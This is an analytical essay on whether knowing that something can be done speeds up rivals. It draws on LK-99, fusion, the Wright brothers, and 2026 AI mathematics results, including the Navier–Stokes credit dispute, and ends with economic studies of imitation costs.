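In late July 2023 a South Korean team posted two papers online claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) included the recipe in *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism*. The recipe was to heat lead oxide and lead sulphate at 725 °C for 24 hours, and copper and phosphorus at 550 °C for 48 hours, then grind the two products together and heat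 them at 925 °C for 5 to 20 hours. This takes less than four days of furnace time. Their main evidence was a sudden change in resistivity at 104.8 °C and a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet.

Dozens of groups tried the recipe, and Dan Garisto described in Nature that August how they explained both signs. On 7 August a team at Peking University reported that its samples balanced on one edge over a magnet because they were ferromagnetic, like iron. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist working in finance, had already made a similar video with compressed graphite and iron filings.

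Explaining the resistivity took specialist knowledge. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised 104.8 °C as roughly the temperature at which copper sulphide changes its crystal structure. The Korean recipe leaves a lot of spare copper and sulphur, which form copper sulphide as an impurity. In *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured pure copper sulphide and found that its resistivity fell more than two-thousandfold as it cooled by about four degrees. LK-99 that contained a lot of copper sulphide showed a similar drop, but it never reached the zero resistivity of a superconductor.

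On 14 August a group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart reported that it had grown LK-99 crystals without using sulphur. They were purple, transparent and insulating. That November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) completed the argument with samples that reproduced the Korean team's odd measurements only when they contained copper sulphide. Researchers went on studying the material, and *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024) counts roughly 160 works on it. In March 2026, *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) traced some remaining magnetic oddities at low temperature mainly to another copper sulphide.

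### Why LK-99 took less time to settle

Most specialists made up their minds about LK-99 in a little over three weeks, only about two weeks faster than they had with cold fusion. The larger difference is that cold fusion kept a following and continued to receive funding.

The posted recipe helped, since nobody had to work out the ingredients from press photographs. It also mattered that a superconductor should work every time someone measures it, whereas even supporters of cold fusion said their effect came and went for unknown reasons. The Energy Research Advisory Board complained that supporters could therefore dismiss any failed experiment. If real cold fusion appeared in only one cell in ten, seven failed cells would only about halve the odds that it was real. If a real superconductor's recipe worked nine times in ten, a single failure would cut the odds to a tenth of what they were.

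LK-99 was harder to refute, because samples varied from batch to batch and believers could blame the early failures on impurities. That excuse failed once experimenters could produce the supposed superconductivity by adding copper sulphide and get an insulator by leaving it out. No single error explained the cold fusion results, so Lewis and the physicist Charles Barnes spent hours on the telephone helping other laboratories find their mistakes one at a time.

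### False claims that led to real work

On 24 March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that his country had achieved controlled fusion. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, had built a secret laboratory for Perón on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake. Richter had not achieved controlled fusion, and a panel that Perón later appointed rejected his work.

Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, heard of Richter's claim shortly before a skiing holiday. He doubted it, but he knew a good deal about hot, thin gases from studying the space between stars, and on the ski lifts he began to think about how to confine one. He came up with the stellarator, the type of machine that Princeton later gave up for the tokamak. By that summer he had government money to study it, and his first model was running in 1953.

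Perón's announcement prompted Spitzer to consider a problem he was able to work on, much as Galileo said the rumour from the Netherlands had done for him, but it taught Spitzer nothing about feasibility. The announcement may have had a similar effect in Moscow. Soviet physicists had been considering magnetic confinement since 1950, and Stalin approved a fusion programme on 5 May 1951, six weeks after Perón spoke. It is hard to say how much time this saved anyone. British physicists were already working on fusion, and early stellarators leaked plasma so badly that by the mid-1960s Spitzer doubted they would ever make a practical reactor.

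A false report can also prolong a bad project. On 1 December 1958 the American magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber, and that foreign observers had seen it. The aircraft was the M-50, which had ordinary jet engines and did not fly until October 1959. Soviet designers had been planning a nuclear bomber, the M-60, since 1955, but they never built it.

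The United States had been trying to develop a nuclear aircraft since 1946, and the programme's supporters used the story to demand faster progress. President Eisenhower told reporters that he had no reliable evidence of a Soviet nuclear plane, and he did not order a crash programme. But the work continued until President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, after some fifteen years and about a billion dollars. Most of those years came before the article, so it can account for only a small part of the cost, at most by making the programme harder to cancel.

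### The Wright brothers

Europe's aviators made the opposite mistake and doubted a machine that worked. Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, and by October 1905 Wilbur could stay in the air for more than half an hour. The brothers then stopped flying for two and a half years because they feared somebody would copy the machine before they sold it. Many people in France concluded that they were bluffing. In 1906 the Paris edition of the New York Herald called the brothers "either fliers or liars", and Ernest Archdeacon, a co-founder of the Aéro-Club de France, was among the loudest doubters.

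The French had more than rumours about the Wrights' work. In April 1903 Octave Chanute, an American engineer and a friend of the brothers, had described their gliding experiments to the club, whose journal printed his talk. Archdeacon had commissioned a copy of the Wrights' 1902 glider, with limited success. The brothers' American patent, granted in May 1906, explained how they twisted the wings to control the aeroplane's roll. Yet when Henri Farman won a prize in France in January 1908 for flying a one-kilometre circuit, he had to make a wide, flat turn. The Wrights had flown their first full circle in 1904.

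On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew for less than two minutes over a racecourse near Le Mans, banking easily into his turns. The doubters apologised. Less than a year later, Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in a monoplane whose wings twisted like the Wrights'.

The French kept trying to fly despite doubting the Wrights, because they were sure that flight was possible and were spending freely on it. But their disbelief made it harder for them to learn which approach to pursue, since few of them studied a method of control that they thought had never worked. Belief alone wasn't enough either, as Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain, took the Wrights seriously and publicised their work, but his own aeroplanes were slow to succeed. The effect of Wilbur's flights at Le Mans can't be credited to a bare existence proof, because the spectators could also see how he turned.

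### How far a claim should move belief

In the search model, a genuine demonstration raises a rival's belief that a technology is feasible from p to 1. A doubtful one raises it by less. Let q be the claim's reliability, meaning the chance that the announcer would claim success if the technology is feasible, and also the chance that it would make no such claim if the technology is not. Bayes' rule then gives the rival's new belief:

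p(after the claim) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The firm that puts the chance of feasibility at 0.3 needs to reach 0.5 before it will start work. Of a thousand such technologies, 300 would be feasible and 700 would not. An announcer who is 95% reliable would claim success for 285 of the feasible ones and 35 of the others, so the firm should raise its belief to 285 in 320, or 89%, and begin. An announcer who is 60% reliable would make 180 true claims and 280 false ones, which raises the firm's belief only to 39%, and it stays out. A claim that is 50% reliable should change nobody's mind, and this firm should start only if the announcer is at least 70% reliable.

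A claim is informative when the announcer would have been unlikely to make it if it were false. Confidence and detail are little help. Richter and Perón were confident and the Korean team gave plenty of detail, yet their claims were false. Checks by outsiders help more. Western physicists accepted the tokamak after British visitors had measured the plasma in Moscow, and Wilbur Wright flew in front of rival builders. Further announcements help only if they don't share the same error. Three independent claims of 60% reliability would raise the firm's estimate to 59%, enough for it to start, but three laboratories with the same heat-sensitive detector would count for little more than one.

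The starting belief also matters. A physicist who gave cold fusion one chance in a million should have put it at about one in 50,000 after hearing the claim from a 95% reliable announcer. Even at those odds, a $60 bottle of heavy water could be a reasonable purchase because the prize was so large. The number of laboratories that join a rush therefore depends heavily on what it costs to try, and is poor evidence that the claim is true.

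A bluff harms a rival most when the rival believes it and the thing can't be done. The firm at 89% would work for as long as ten and a half years before quitting, time its staff could have spent on something else. At Caltech, the search for cold fusion took over a neutron detector that physicists were using to study the stars. But if the technology turns out to be feasible, the bluffer has persuaded a competitor to start on something that works. A leader that hasn't yet succeeded usually can't know whether its bluff will waste a rival's time or help the rival.

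An announcer that often bluffs becomes less credible, so rivals will react less when it tells the truth. That might suit a leader that wants to be left alone, but customers also stop believing it. The Wrights had a working aeroplane to sell in 1905 but found no buyer until early 1908, when the US Army and a French syndicate signed contracts that required the brothers to fly it in front of witnesses.

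## Does knowing that a problem can be solved help people and AI solve it?

Mathematics is a cleaner test than bombs or lasers of whether knowing that a problem can be solved helps others solve it. A mathematician who hears that somebody has solved a problem needs only time and, lately, computing power to try it, rather than materials such as uranium or ruby. Success is also easier to establish, because specialists can check a published proof, whereas French aviators could doubt the Wrights for years. Some proofs are now written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI (2026) gave similar reasons for testing its models on mathematics, saying that the problems are precise and that a long argument works only if all of it holds together.

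Few mathematicians doubt that a clearly stated yes-or-no question has an answer, but they do doubt whether anyone can prove it with the methods available. A report of a solution removes that doubt. If the report also includes the answer, mathematicians know which side to try to prove. Suppose nine members of a ten-person team are trying to prove a conjecture that almost everyone believes, and one is looking for a counterexample. If they hear that somebody has proved the conjecture false, the nine can join the search for a counterexample, and ten times as much work goes into the approach that can succeed. If they hear only that somebody has settled it, they don't know whether to switch.

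### Puzzles and the four-minute mile

Psychologists can study the effect of expecting a solution by measuring how long people work on puzzles that have none. In *Giving Up Problem Solving* (2011), Stephen Payne and Geoffrey Duggan used water-jar puzzles, in which the player pours water between jars of fixed sizes until one holds a target amount. Volunteers worked longer on the impossible puzzles when they expected more of the puzzles to be solvable. The search model predicts the same, since a higher p postpones quitting. But persisting with an impossible puzzle doesn't show that people would solve more of the possible ones, and a short session of water-jar puzzles is very different from work on a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades.

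The usual example from outside the laboratory is the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first one on 6 May 1954, in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds. John Landy of Australia was the only other man to do it within a year, running about 3:58 in Finland 46 days after Bannister. The next three men did it in a single race in London on 28 May 1955. The popular story, in which Bannister broke a mental barrier and runners everywhere soon followed, exaggerates how quickly others did it.

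Landy's run is the best evidence for the story, because he beat his previous best by several seconds. But before Bannister succeeded, Landy had already come within about two seconds of four minutes and arranged to race in Finland. He also had a strong opponent there in Chris Chataway, one of Bannister's pacemakers. Wes Santee, an American chasing the same record, came within a second of four minutes but never broke it, although he too knew that it could be done. The record had stood at 4:01.4 since 1945, so a runner could easily believe that somebody would soon take off another second and a half.

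### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. Formally, the number of pairs would grow no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

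On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and had given it this problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems.

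The grid that Erdős used comes from a simple number system, and the new construction replaces that system with an endless series of more complicated ones. Most of the ingredients had already been published. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) note that the idea of looking for counterexamples in such systems was not entirely new, but that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. Experts who believed it, like the nine team members above, had little reason to spend years trying to refute it.

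Rivals soon matched the result. The mathematician Xiao Ma also got the disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a model already on sale to the public, with the help of some hints. According to the essay *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, whose writer read the whole transcript, the model was told that a disproof was already known, then asked to come up with a few profound ideas and expand on one of them. The title refers to the Disney elephant who thinks he needs a magic feather to fly. The writer suggests, half seriously, that OpenAI's new model had improved mainly in that it no longer needed to be told the problem had been solved. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier.

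The hints helped the model more than the essay acknowledges. The first told it which side to take on a question that most experts had got wrong. The last may also have pointed it to the right approach, if whoever chose the idea to expand on already knew what the published proof looked like. A program could instead tell the model to pursue every idea in turn, as the essay points out, but if one idea in five were right, the model would have to work through three on average instead of one. If the model could search the web, it could also have found the published proof.

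A single transcript also can't show how much the hints helped. Suppose a model disproves the conjecture in two runs out of a hundred without hints and in ten out of a hundred with them. The hints made success five times as likely, but a successful transcript might look much the same with or without them. The essay reasonably calls for AI companies to check whether older models can make the discoveries they credit to new ones, but that would test the models rather than the hints. Testing the hints would require running one model many times on the same problem with the same computing budget, telling it in some runs that the problem is open, in others that somebody has solved it, and in others that the conjecture is false. This is practical, since OpenAI has already measured how often its models disprove this conjecture with different amounts of computing. The experiment would also be interesting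 because a model that has learned from its training text that a problem is famously hard may give up early. If so, being told that the problem has been solved would help the model more than it would help a newcomer who has never heard of the problem.

Within days, Anthropic's staff reported that their model Claude Mythos could disprove the conjecture too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, the staff gave the problem to separate copies of the model. One copy then summarised the approaches the others had found and passed them to further copies, which worked independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. The Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas called its proof "cute" and "simple", and took it as a sign of a "serious overhang", meaning that existing models could already make discoveries that nobody had yet used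 them to make.

Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so the model may have had the ability to solve the problem for weeks. If so, OpenAI's announcement saved Anthropic time by showing which problem to try with a model it already had, much as physicists knew which pulses to look for once they heard about fission. Without the announcement, Anthropic might have tried the problem a month later or never, since Erdős left many others.

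### The Navier–Stokes rumour

An even less informative piece of news came before the most famous AI proof of that summer. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a flow that starts smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A solver can win by proving any of four official versions. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D require a blowup and allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid.

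Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for about a year. On 15 August 2026, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, they found a blowup with smooth forcing in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had checked it in Lean by 22 August and planned to spend more time on a readable version before publishing.

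On 1 September, people at OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company realised only later that the rumour came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. They had been working on the Euler equations, which are not on the prize list, so the rumour was wrong. It still prompted real work, as did Perón's false claim to have achieved fusion on Huemul.

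It also gave OpenAI little idea of where to look. The company set its agents (copies of a model that can act on their own, run code and message one another) to work on every open Millennium problem, a few other important problems and some easier related ones. For Navier–Stokes, it gave all four versions to different groups. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, the Euler question with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler result, and had Codex pass the best ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof of version C, which also settles D, on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

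The agents wrote 300 billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that a customer would have paid $15 million for all the tokens, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes, at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the company's own computing cost at several million dollars.

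### How much did the rumour do?

Sam Altman said OpenAI tried the problem because of the rumours about Anthropic's models. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he said, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Like the news that reached Galileo, the rumour gave OpenAI's staff a reason to start that week. It may also have raised their estimate of what a language model could do, even though what it described hadn't happened.

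The new model probably mattered far more than the rumour. OpenAI had been training it only since 28 August, and said it was already better at mathematics than any earlier model. A laboratory with such a model would have tried it on the best-known open problems sooner or later. The rumour might have saved OpenAI a month if it would otherwise have waited until October, or a few days if a researcher would have thought of trying the problem the following week. Many other people heard the rumour, which Bubeck described as viral, but OpenAI, which had a proof by the weekend, also had an exceptional model and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

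OpenAI's own Euler result, rather than the rumour, then persuaded the company to give up on the other Millennium problems and concentrate on this one. In the search model, a firm's belief rises when its rival succeeds, but it can also rise when the firm itself partly succeeds, as OpenAI did within about two days of starting. The rumour may have prompted those two days of work, without which OpenAI could not have had its encouraging result.

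### Did OpenAI learn more than the rumour?

This account would be wrong if OpenAI had also learned how Buckmaster and Alpöge were approaching the problem. Buckmaster suspects that it might have. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes him as writing that "it was a bright red flag" when OpenAI's mathematicians told him on 6 September that their proof was "forced". He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to use a smooth force. He had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. He also says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after receiving information about the pair's work. He has called for an independent investigation, but stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and isn't accusing anyone.

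OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody looked up the pair's data. It conceded that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The timing makes this possible, because the pair had a checked Euler proof six days before training of the new model began. Bubeck added that his team had no research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics and so could not have steered the mathematics. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Noam Brown said that the model ran without live access to the web.

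The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. OpenAI calls them significantly different, and its Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force, while the pair's result includes an outside force. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

Published research could explain that similarity. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent several years developing the approach. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combine an endless series of layers, each a well-behaved solution to the equations, into a flow that blows up. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, but the force needed to drive the combined flow was no longer smooth,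 so it didn't meet the prize rules. The remaining step was to keep the force smooth. Quanta Magazine judges that both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on the pair's work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) likewise says that OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy and that OpenAI's paper cites the earlier research.

OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found those papers. The word "forced" is weaker evidence than Buckmaster first thought, because versions C and D of the official problem allow a force and OpenAI had prompted groups of agents with all four versions. The agents settled within days on a route most specialists had passed over, which is still odd. But the specialists had invested their careers in other methods, while the 10,000 agents had no such investment and were told to try a diversity of approaches. On the public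 evidence, the proof can be explained without a leak, though only OpenAI's records could rule one out. TNW suggests that the agents' logs would help settle the matter, as would the terms on which the pair used OpenAI's products, since those determine whether the company could train on their drafts.

The quarrel over credit is harder to judge because it concerns what was said on private calls. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked him to remove Alpöge as an author and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck denies asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it wrong for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Altman says OpenAI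 had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. OpenAI recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem and does not intend to claim the million dollars.

### Two refutations in one day

Seven weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that they had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n attempts, and under the hypothesis, the running time of any method must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

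Anthropic's dates count against reading the two announcements as another case of one company hearing of the other's success and rushing to match it. According to Anthropic's statement on the origins of the proof, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, ten days before either company announced anything, so OpenAI's announcement can't have helped Claude find it. Anthropic did know of OpenAI's claim by the time it posted its paper, late in the evening of 26 October in California, since it describes the two results in the statement as independent and concurrent.

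We can't tell from the statement what OpenAI knew. A rumour about Claude's result could have reached OpenAI during those ten days, and Anthropic could have heard before 16 October that its rival was trying. But no public demonstration led Anthropic to the algorithm, and a private rumour would be a poor explanation for a proof that took Claude only 14 million output tokens. That is about one nine-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes, though Anthropic may have counted only the successful run. When two laboratories try models of similar strength on famous problems, they will sometimes solve the same one in the same month. Janssen and Metius may also have invented their telescopes independently in 1608, within weeks of Lipperhey.

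If Claude had found the algorithm on 5 November instead, Anthropic would have matched OpenAI in ten days, and people would have said that it succeeded because it knew the problem could be solved. It is similarly unclear whether this kind of knowledge helped Mythos with the unit distance problem, because Anthropic's staff reported their success only after OpenAI reported its own.

OpenAI's news may have affected when Anthropic published its paper. The paper carried a label saying that AI had written most of the text and that humans understood "some parts" of it. This suggests that Anthropic would have liked more time, though its researchers had worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

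### Tao's warning

Buckmaster and Alpöge also had to rush once they learned that word had reached OpenAI. They gave up on their careful write-up and published just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew a general lesson from the episode in a post that Willison reproduced on 9 September. He wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. He worried that mathematicians would respond by no longer sharing promising research directions, breaking with centuries of open science. He had already argued that good open problems were being mined like a non-renewable resource. His point is partly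 that a field can learn more from slow work on a problem than from the answer alone.

Something similar may be happening in computer security. Willison cites the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that a rumour of a bug is now enough for somebody to find it, because anyone who hears of an unrepaired flaw in a program can set agents to look for it. Such a rumour names the program, so it gives more direction than OpenAI had on 1 September. In both cases, searching now takes so little effort, at least for those with the right model, that people act on news they would once have dismissed.

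Tao's fear rests mostly on one case so far, and in that case secrecy would have given Buckmaster and Alpöge limited protection. They had not published their Euler result when the rumour about it spread, and the rumour got its contents wrong. Earlier secrecy would have made more difference, because if Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not shared their method, both the pair and OpenAI's agents would have had to find another approach. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster, and added, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves."

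## How much cheaper and faster is imitation than invention?

Most imitators are companies copying an ordinary product, such as a drug or a pump. Economists usually measure how much they save with the imitation cost ratio, which is the cost of copying an innovation divided by the cost of the original. In the best-known study it averaged about 0.65, so imitators saved roughly a third. That saving reflects more than knowing that the product could be made, because a company that copies a pump can also buy one, take it apart and see how well it sells.

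### Forty-eight new products

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner compared the cost of inventing 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries with the cost of copying them. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they chose major firms in the north-eastern United States, and then recent products of those firms, more or less at random. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, so the figures for those come from experience. For the other 14, which nobody had yet copied, the innovating firms estimated what a copy would take.

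Imitation cost covered everything up to the launch of the copy, including applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. If the original had a patent, the cost of inventing a way around it counted too. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's applied research on the copy, if it did any, to the day the copy went on sale. The economists measured the innovator's time the same way.

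On average, copying cost about 65% as much as inventing and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as inventing. For about half, copying took either less than 40% as long as inventing or longer than inventing.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better. Mansfield found that in many of these cases the innovator had more know-how than its rivals, gained over years of making related products and not revealed in its patents. The rivals knew that the product worked and could buy one, but they still had to acquire that experience themselves.

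Patents usually raised the cost of copying only slightly. The firms estimated a median increase of 11% for patented products. The median was about 30% for drugs, where a rival without a patent in its way could often work out the composition cheaply and start production. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the increase was under 20% for 23 of 33 products, but that the patent at least doubled the cost for six. Rivals copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

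### When the clock starts

Catch-up time is measured from the leader's success, not from the imitator's first day of work, so the 70% figure alone does not determine it. Suppose an innovator takes five years to develop a product and a rival needs three and a half to copy it, a time ratio of 0.70. If the rival begins on launch day, its catch-up time is three and a half years. If it first waits two years to see whether the product sells, its catch-up time is five and a half years. If it began a year before the launch, its catch-up time is two and a half years.

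Rivals can begin before a launch because plans leak. Using data from 100 American firms, Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months of the decision, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. News of a decision is not an existence proof, since the project may still fail. The same was true of the missing physics papers that Flerov noticed in 1942. But a rival that starts work on hearing the news may finish soon after the leader, and an observer could easily credit the launch for the rival's speed.

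Rivals take longer to build on what they learn than to learn it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how ideas spread and finds that the most common lag between firms averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's because a firm can know how a rival's product works years before it has any related work of its own to publish.

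Historical data give a stronger reason to doubt that knowing something works explains how quickly it is imitated. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between the commercial launch of each of 46 major new products and the arrival of later competitors. This interval averaged almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

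In both 1900 and 1980, competitors could tell that a new product was feasible because it was already on sale. That knowledge therefore can't explain the tenfold fall in the time before they entered the market. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, helped by growing markets. The earlier interval of 33 years is also a poor guide to how long copying took, since nobody may have been trying to compete for some of that time.

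### How firms learn from one another

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated methods of learning about a competitor's technology on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Method of learning | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
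| Independent research and development | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.83 | 4.07 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Patent documents | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The questionnaire did not ask about simply knowing that something could be done, so its results can't show how an existence proof compares with these methods. They do show that taking a product apart teaches a rival more about the product than about how to make it, as Europe's potters discovered. The product itself may also be hard to understand. Managers in a few industries, including guided missiles and food machinery, reported very high copying costs whether or not there was a patent, and Levin and colleagues presume that complexity was the reason.

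Conversations scored low on average, but their ratings varied widely between industries. In 43 of the 130 industries, managers rated hiring and conversation as the two best ways to learn about a new process. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers might talk to competitors because much of the specialised know-how they need is unpublished, and the people most likely to have it often work for firms that make similar products.

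Levin and colleagues also asked what it would cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a share of the innovator's spending on research and development. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was half or less in 67 of 127 industries. For a major patented product, it was more than three quarters in 105 of them, including 12 where managers thought nobody could copy the product in time to matter. In most industries, managers expected to duplicate a typical unpatented product within a year, but in only 8 of 129 did they expect to do so for a major patented one.

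These answers are the managers' opinions, and they leave out the factory and marketing costs that Mansfield included, so the percentages are not directly comparable with his. Still, people usually apply the argument about existence proofs to breakthroughs, and the managers expected imitators to save the smallest percentage on those.

An innovator can survive being copied quickly. For new products, managers rated sales and service (5.6) and lead time (5.4) as better protection than patents (4.3). An innovator with a year's start and a good sales force may keep most of its customers even after rivals learn to make the product.

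### Dividing up the saving

Suppose an innovator spends $10 million and five years on a new kind of pump, and a rival copies it for $6.5 million in three and a half years, in line with Mansfield's average ratios. The rival saves $3.5 million and 18 months. The table divides that saving among what the rival gained from the innovator's success. Every amount in it is assumed for illustration.

| What the rival has | What it can skip | Money saved | Time saved |
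|---|---|---|---|
| News that the pump works | A feasibility study | $0.3 million | 2 months |
| Knowledge of the general approach | Two designs that the innovator tried and dropped | $1.0 million | 6 months |
| A pump to take apart | Much of the detailed design | $0.9 million | 5 months |
| Proof of demand | Market trials | $0.5 million | 2 months |
| Suppliers who already make the parts | Developing a special seal | $0.5 million | 2 months |
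| An engineer hired from the innovator | Mistakes in starting up the factory | $0.3 million | 1 month |
| **Total** | | **$3.5 million** | **18 months** |

On these assumptions, the bare existence proof accounts for about 9% of the money saved and 11% of the time saved. But suppose the innovator had spent $1.5 million on a pilot plant solely to find out whether the pump could work, and the rival's other savings came to only $2 million. The existence proof would then account for 43% of the money saved, but the imitation cost ratio would still be 0.65, so we can't work out the existence proof's share of the savings from the ratio alone.

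The parts also overlap. If the rival hires the engineer before it has seen the pump, she can tell it which approach worked, and the $1 million saved on failed designs comes from her. If it takes a pump apart first, she has less to add. Proof of demand is a different kind of benefit because it informs the rival's estimate of the size of the prize (V in the search model) rather than the chance that the technology works (p). A rival that never doubted the engineering might have stayed out of the market until it saw the pump selling.

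Another problem is that the ratio compares two different firms, whereas time saved compares the same rival with and without the demonstration. Suppose a weak firm copies the pump for $10 million, as much as the innovator spent. It seems to have saved nothing, but it might have needed $20 million to invent the pump by itself. A stronger firm that copies the pump for $6.5 million might have needed only $7 million to invent it.

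### Projects that leave no ratio

An abandoned imitation has no final cost to compare with the original's. If firms tend to give up on the products that are hardest to copy, the finished copies will make imitation look cheaper than it is. Mansfield found evidence of this, since rivals were more likely to copy a product within four years when copying it was cheap. Including the 14 products that nobody had copied helps correct the average, but their figures came from the innovators, who had not tried to copy the products and might not have known about rivals that had tried and failed.

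The effect could be large. Suppose an original costs 100 and ten firms try to copy it. Six succeed at a cost of 60 each, and four quit after spending 50 each. The finished copies alone give a cost ratio of 0.60. But the ten firms together spent 560 to produce six copies, or about 93 per copy, which reduces the saving from 40 to about 7.

The comparison also leaves out innovators' failures, because all 48 products had reached the market. This makes imitation look less attractive than it is, since the benefit of an existence proof is that imitators can avoid ideas that don't work. If innovators typically spend 100 on each of two ideas to get one that works, each success costs them 200. An imitator that copies only the successes for 65 each pays about a third as much.

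In the search model, the ratio can even make copying look slower than inventing. In the earlier example, firms that start at 0.7 and succeed before giving up take 1.8 years on average. A rival with equal skill that starts after hearing of a success never gives up, and it takes five years on average. Copying seems to take 2.7 times as long as inventing, even though the news saves time by keeping such rivals from quitting.

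### What the imitator already knew

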